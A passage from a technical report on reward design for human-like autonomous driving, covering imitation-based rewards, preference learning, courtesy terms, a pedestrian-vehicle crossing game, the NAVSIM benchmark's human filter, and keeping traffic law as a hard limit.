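| Goes ahead 70% of the time | −0.61 | 0 |

The log-probability reward favours a policy that always takes the most common action, while the KL penalty favours one whose actions vary as people's do. The experimental results are consistent with this. Adding the log-probability term to a reward for reaching the goal gave a realism score of 0.69, and adding the KL penalty instead gave 0.73.

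Chang and colleagues trained on 10,000 scenes recorded by Waymo and tested how closely eight seconds of simulated driving resembled human driving. These are the results for vehicles:

| Method | Realism (maximum 1) | Average distance from the recorded path, closest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| Self-play with a simpler model of human driving | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
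| CAT-K, the reference model | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

SPACeR closes a little over half the gap in realism between plain self-play and the reference model, and it simulates about nine times as many scenes per second as that model. For pedestrians and cyclists, it raises realism from 0.648 to 0.729. The policy also does not need a reward for reaching its goal, a term that tends to make simulated drivers rush.

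Cornelisse points out in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and departures from the road make up half of the realism score, so a policy can score better by crashing less without driving more like a person. Crashing less doesn't explain all of SPACeR's gain, because the part of the score for speeds and accelerations also rose, from 0.327 to 0.411. Another flaw, found by Chang and colleagues, is that the score penalised a car for driving straight on, without crossing the kerb, because the recorded car had turned into a car park.

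SPACeR is meant to supply realistic traffic for testing other systems. Its reward penalizes collisions and leaving the road, but not breaking traffic rules. The experiments did not include people's opinions of the driving.

### Asking people to judge

People can also judge drives directly. The usual method shows them two drives and asks which is better, then fits a reward R so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

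If three quarters of the judges prefer drive A to drive B, the fitted reward for A is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. The same kind of ranking can be used to check a hand-written reward before training, but here the reward is fitted to it. Judges can mark down a lawful drive for being frightening or a smooth one for being rude, and a recording alone doesn't include those judgements.

Comparisons take people's time, so some researchers look for reactions they can record without a questionnaire. The motion-planning review describes a system that refines its safety constraints whenever the user takes over the controls. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) compares an adaptive driver-assistance function with its fixed version, using 43 participants in a simulator. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous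 Vehicle Control* (2026) builds a reward model from neuro-cognitive data collected while people drove in virtual reality.

The choice of participants affects what such a reward can represent. In one study, the 43 participants all worked for the same organisation and regularly used driver assistance. In the virtual-reality study, the researchers recruited 32 people, with an average age of about 26, and excluded 12 for motion sickness or lack of engagement. They told participants to reach the destination as fast as possible without colliding, so the reactions may undervalue patience. Participants in both studies were inside the car, so a reward based on their reactions contains no direct information about how a cyclist or the driver behind would feel.

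### Charging the car for trouble it causes others

A courtesy term includes other road users' interests in the ego vehicle's reward. *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car Following Model* (2022) applies the fitted headway reward and the TTC penalty to the vehicle behind as well as to the ego vehicle. This discourages the ego vehicle from braking abruptly in front of it.

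Reusing the fitted headway curve for the vehicle behind can unintentionally reward the ego vehicle for reducing the gap between them. If the driver behind has chosen to stay 3 seconds back, the follower's headway earns the ego vehicle only 0.09 points. The ego vehicle could raise that to 0.66 by slowing down until the follower is 1.3 seconds behind. A better term would count only the delay or hard braking that the ego vehicle causes. Designers can measure this in a simulator by running the scene with and without the manoeuvre, then penalise the difference.

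Designers also have to decide how much another person's inconvenience should count. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Learn2Drive*, use an angle φ taken from a psychological measure called social value orientation:

U = cos φ × U_self + sin φ × U_others

When the angle φ is 0°, the reward counts only the car's own outcome. At 45° it weights the car and others equally, and at 90° it counts only others. Suppose pulling out now gains the car 1 point but loses the driver behind 2 points through hard braking. The car should pull out only if cos φ is greater than 2 sin φ, which means φ must be below about 27°.

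In simulations, changing an automated car's aim from saving its own energy to improving traffic flow raised the average speed of the vehicles behind it by at least 38%. This comparison overstates the benefit, because a car that considers only its own energy use can be unusually obstructive. The drivers behind it were also modelled with equations rather than being real people.

Real drivers may adapt to the automated car. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, 2026) put people in a driving simulator with automated cars that yielded, did not yield or responded to what the person did. Participants' driving differed significantly between the three. A courtesy term tuned on simulated followers who never adapt could therefore misjudge how much trouble a manoeuvre causes real drivers.

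### Social norms from a crossing game

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) tested learned norms on people who had not supplied the data. In the study, 96 participants played 3,456 rounds of a simple game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, both heading for the same crossing point. Players could change only their speed. Each started with 50 points and lost some for every change of speed. Whoever crossed first gained 50 points. A collision left the vehicle's player with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

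The researchers compared successful rounds with unsuccessful ones and identified three principles:

- The outcome becomes predictable early. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of a neural network's forecast of who would cross first or whether the two would collide.
- One player presses on while the other gives way. They calculated a social value angle for each player and found that the two angles added up to about 90° in successful rounds.
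- The player with the advantage, such as a shorter distance to the crossing point, usually goes first.

They wrote these principles into the instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and trained a small, fast network to copy its decisions. Then 24 new participants played against this social-norm network and three others made the same way from different instructions. The table shows how much higher the two players' combined score was with the social-norm network.

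| Compared with | Gain in combined score |
|---|---|
| A network given only the task description | nearly four times as high |
| A network told to infer the other player's intention first | 51% |
| A network told to put avoiding collisions first | 12% |
| Two people playing each other | 43% |

The participants also scored more against this network than against any of the others, so it wasn't winning at their expense. Its lead over the network trained to avoid collisions was modest, which suggests that much of the gain came from crashing less.

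The test more relevant to this report used reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues trained one policy on the task alone and another with added penalties for an uncertain outcome and for angles that did not add up to 90°, plus a reward for the two players' joint welfare. During training, the estimated collision probability settled at about 0.15 for the first policy and 0.05 for the second. In a tournament of ten programs, the second policy had the highest individual score and the highest combined score with its opponents.

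That result doesn't isolate the effect of the norms, because the second policy also had twice the weight on collision probability and a lower weight on progress, and either change could have reduced collisions. That policy played only against other programs, so the evidence from human opponents concerns the instructed language model.

The game has no right-of-way rule either. The vehicle tended to go first even from equal starting positions. The researchers' instructions encouraged it to be more assertive because it had less to lose in a crash. At a real crossing where pedestrians have priority, a car that learned this norm would be exploiting the danger it poses to them in order to go first.

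### Violations that the NAVSIM score excuses

Human behaviour can also enter a reward through a benchmark. NAVSIM scores four-second driving plans in scenes recorded from real traffic. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe its second version, whose extended score is

score = collisions × drivable area × direction × traffic lights × (5 progress + 5 TTC + 2 lane-keeping + 2 comfort + 2 consistency) / 16

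Every component runs from 0 to 1, and a zero in any of the first four reduces the whole score to zero. Before combining the components, the program applies a human filter. The exact rule, given in *CLOVER* (2026), is that the policy's score for a component becomes 1 if the recorded human scored 0 on it, and otherwise stays the same. Cao and colleagues show the filter on all nine components, while *DriveWLA* (2026) lists eight and leaves out the last, which compares successive plans.

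The filter is sensible because a human who briefly used the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle did nothing wrong, and a mislabelled map can make lawful driving look like a violation. But it excuses any failure by the policy on a component the human also failed, however much worse the policy's failure is. If the human spent one second in the oncoming lane and scored 0 for direction, a policy that stays there for all four seconds still receives full marks for direction.

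As a training reward, the filtered score could teach a policy to break rules. Suppose the recorded human ran a red light, and a policy that waits earns 0.2 for progress while one that goes earns 1. Both policies get full marks on everything apart from progress and the traffic light.

| Policy | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Waits at the light | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Runs the light | 0 | 1 |

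The filter reverses the ranking. If the scenes where people run lights were scattered at random, the penalties in all the other scenes would probably outweigh their effect. But if people mostly run lights in recognisable circumstances, such as just after the signal changes, the policy can learn to run lights in those circumstances.

Designers already train with parts of this score. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) uses traffic-light compliance, lane-keeping and comfort as training signals, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) uses component scores to teach a planner about alternatives to the human's path. Designers who do this should use the unfiltered components and write out the exceptions they accept, such as crossing into a clear oncoming lane to get around a blockage.

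Cao and colleagues warn that the filter could hide important failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety". An audit, *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (August 2026), found that the filter can also carry a technical fault into policies' scores. In one version of NAVSIM, a numerical instability made the simulated human appear to break rules, and the filter then gave policies credit on the same components. Policies that could not observe other road users no longer ranked last. On a set of 450 scenes, replacing the faulty solver returned them to last place, even with the filter still on. Results also depend on the version of the filter, so *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after a correction under separate names.

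### Learning only what the law leaves open

The main objection to all these methods is that people tailgate, speed and roll through stop signs, so a reward learned from their driving will encourage the same behavior. A KL penalty can also penalize a policy for obeying traffic rules. If 95% of drivers roll through a stop sign, a policy that always stops has a divergence of ln 20, or about 3.0, from human behavior, compared with 0.05 for a policy that always rolls through.

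The usual reply is to keep the legal requirements as limits and learn from people only how to choose among the actions the law allows. At the stop sign, designers could remove movements that break the rule from the reference model's options and rescale the remaining probabilities. The policy would then have to stop, but it could still learn from people how gently to brake. Zhu and colleagues also accept part of the objection, noting that people may not drive optimally and that passengers may not want a car that drives as they do.

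The passenger-directed system described earlier combines the two by adding hand-written penalties for speeding and running red lights to the fitted headway reward. The legal part was harder to get right. Penalties based on the distance to a red light either made the car stop too early or let it avoid the penalty and drive on. The designers solved this by placing an invisible vehicle of zero length at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red, so that the car stopped behind it as it would behind any other vehicle. They report reliable compliance in simulation.

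Stronger evidence comes from public roads. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested four planners in Las Vegas for Motional, a self-driving car company. The TreeIRL planner first searches for up to 100 promising ways to speed up or slow down, using a hand-written reward with penalties for collisions, short gaps and passing a red light. A scorer trained by inverse reinforcement learning on 1,360 hours of expert driving then picks the most human-like one. The planners controlled only speed, and a safety driver could take over at any time.

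| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of slow driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 116 | 7.7 | none reported |
| Human-like scorer alone | 64 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| Human-like scorer with a safety filter | 88 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| TreeIRL | 268 | 17.9 | 134 |

Choosing the most human-like option without a safety check was by far the least safe approach. Adding a filter reduced takeovers but made the car drive slowly and brake more harshly, probably because the filter sometimes left few good options. TreeIRL did better because its search concentrated on suitable options before the scorer chose among them. The takeover counts are small (15 for TreeIRL and 13 for the filtered planner), and the safety drivers decided for themselves when to intervene, but the difference in slow driving is large.

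These tests support the reply more strongly on safety than on compliance with traffic law. TreeIRL's search treats the speed limit as a target, penalizing driving 2 m/s above it as much as driving 2 m/s below it. In detailed 30-second simulations, TreeIRL spent an average of 5 seconds above the limit, the longest of the four planners. In road tests, it also needed four takeovers for traffic lights. A fair test of the reply would make the speed limit a maximum and check whether the car still drove naturally.

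Another option is to train a policy only on good drivers, as the draft British principles would require. In the crossing game, however, Yang and colleagues found that an imitator trained only on the most successful rounds did worse than those trained on a wider range. They suggest that this was because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start. Designers may therefore need to include recordings of mistakes and recoveries, and still penalise the mistakes.

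For following distance, the limit would mostly determine the car's headway. If designers forbid headways below 2 seconds and use the fitted reward for longer ones, the reward is highest at 2 seconds because the curve falls beyond that point. The human data then only discourages the car from leaving a longer gap. Designers can learn more from human data about merging, where the law rarely sets a gap.
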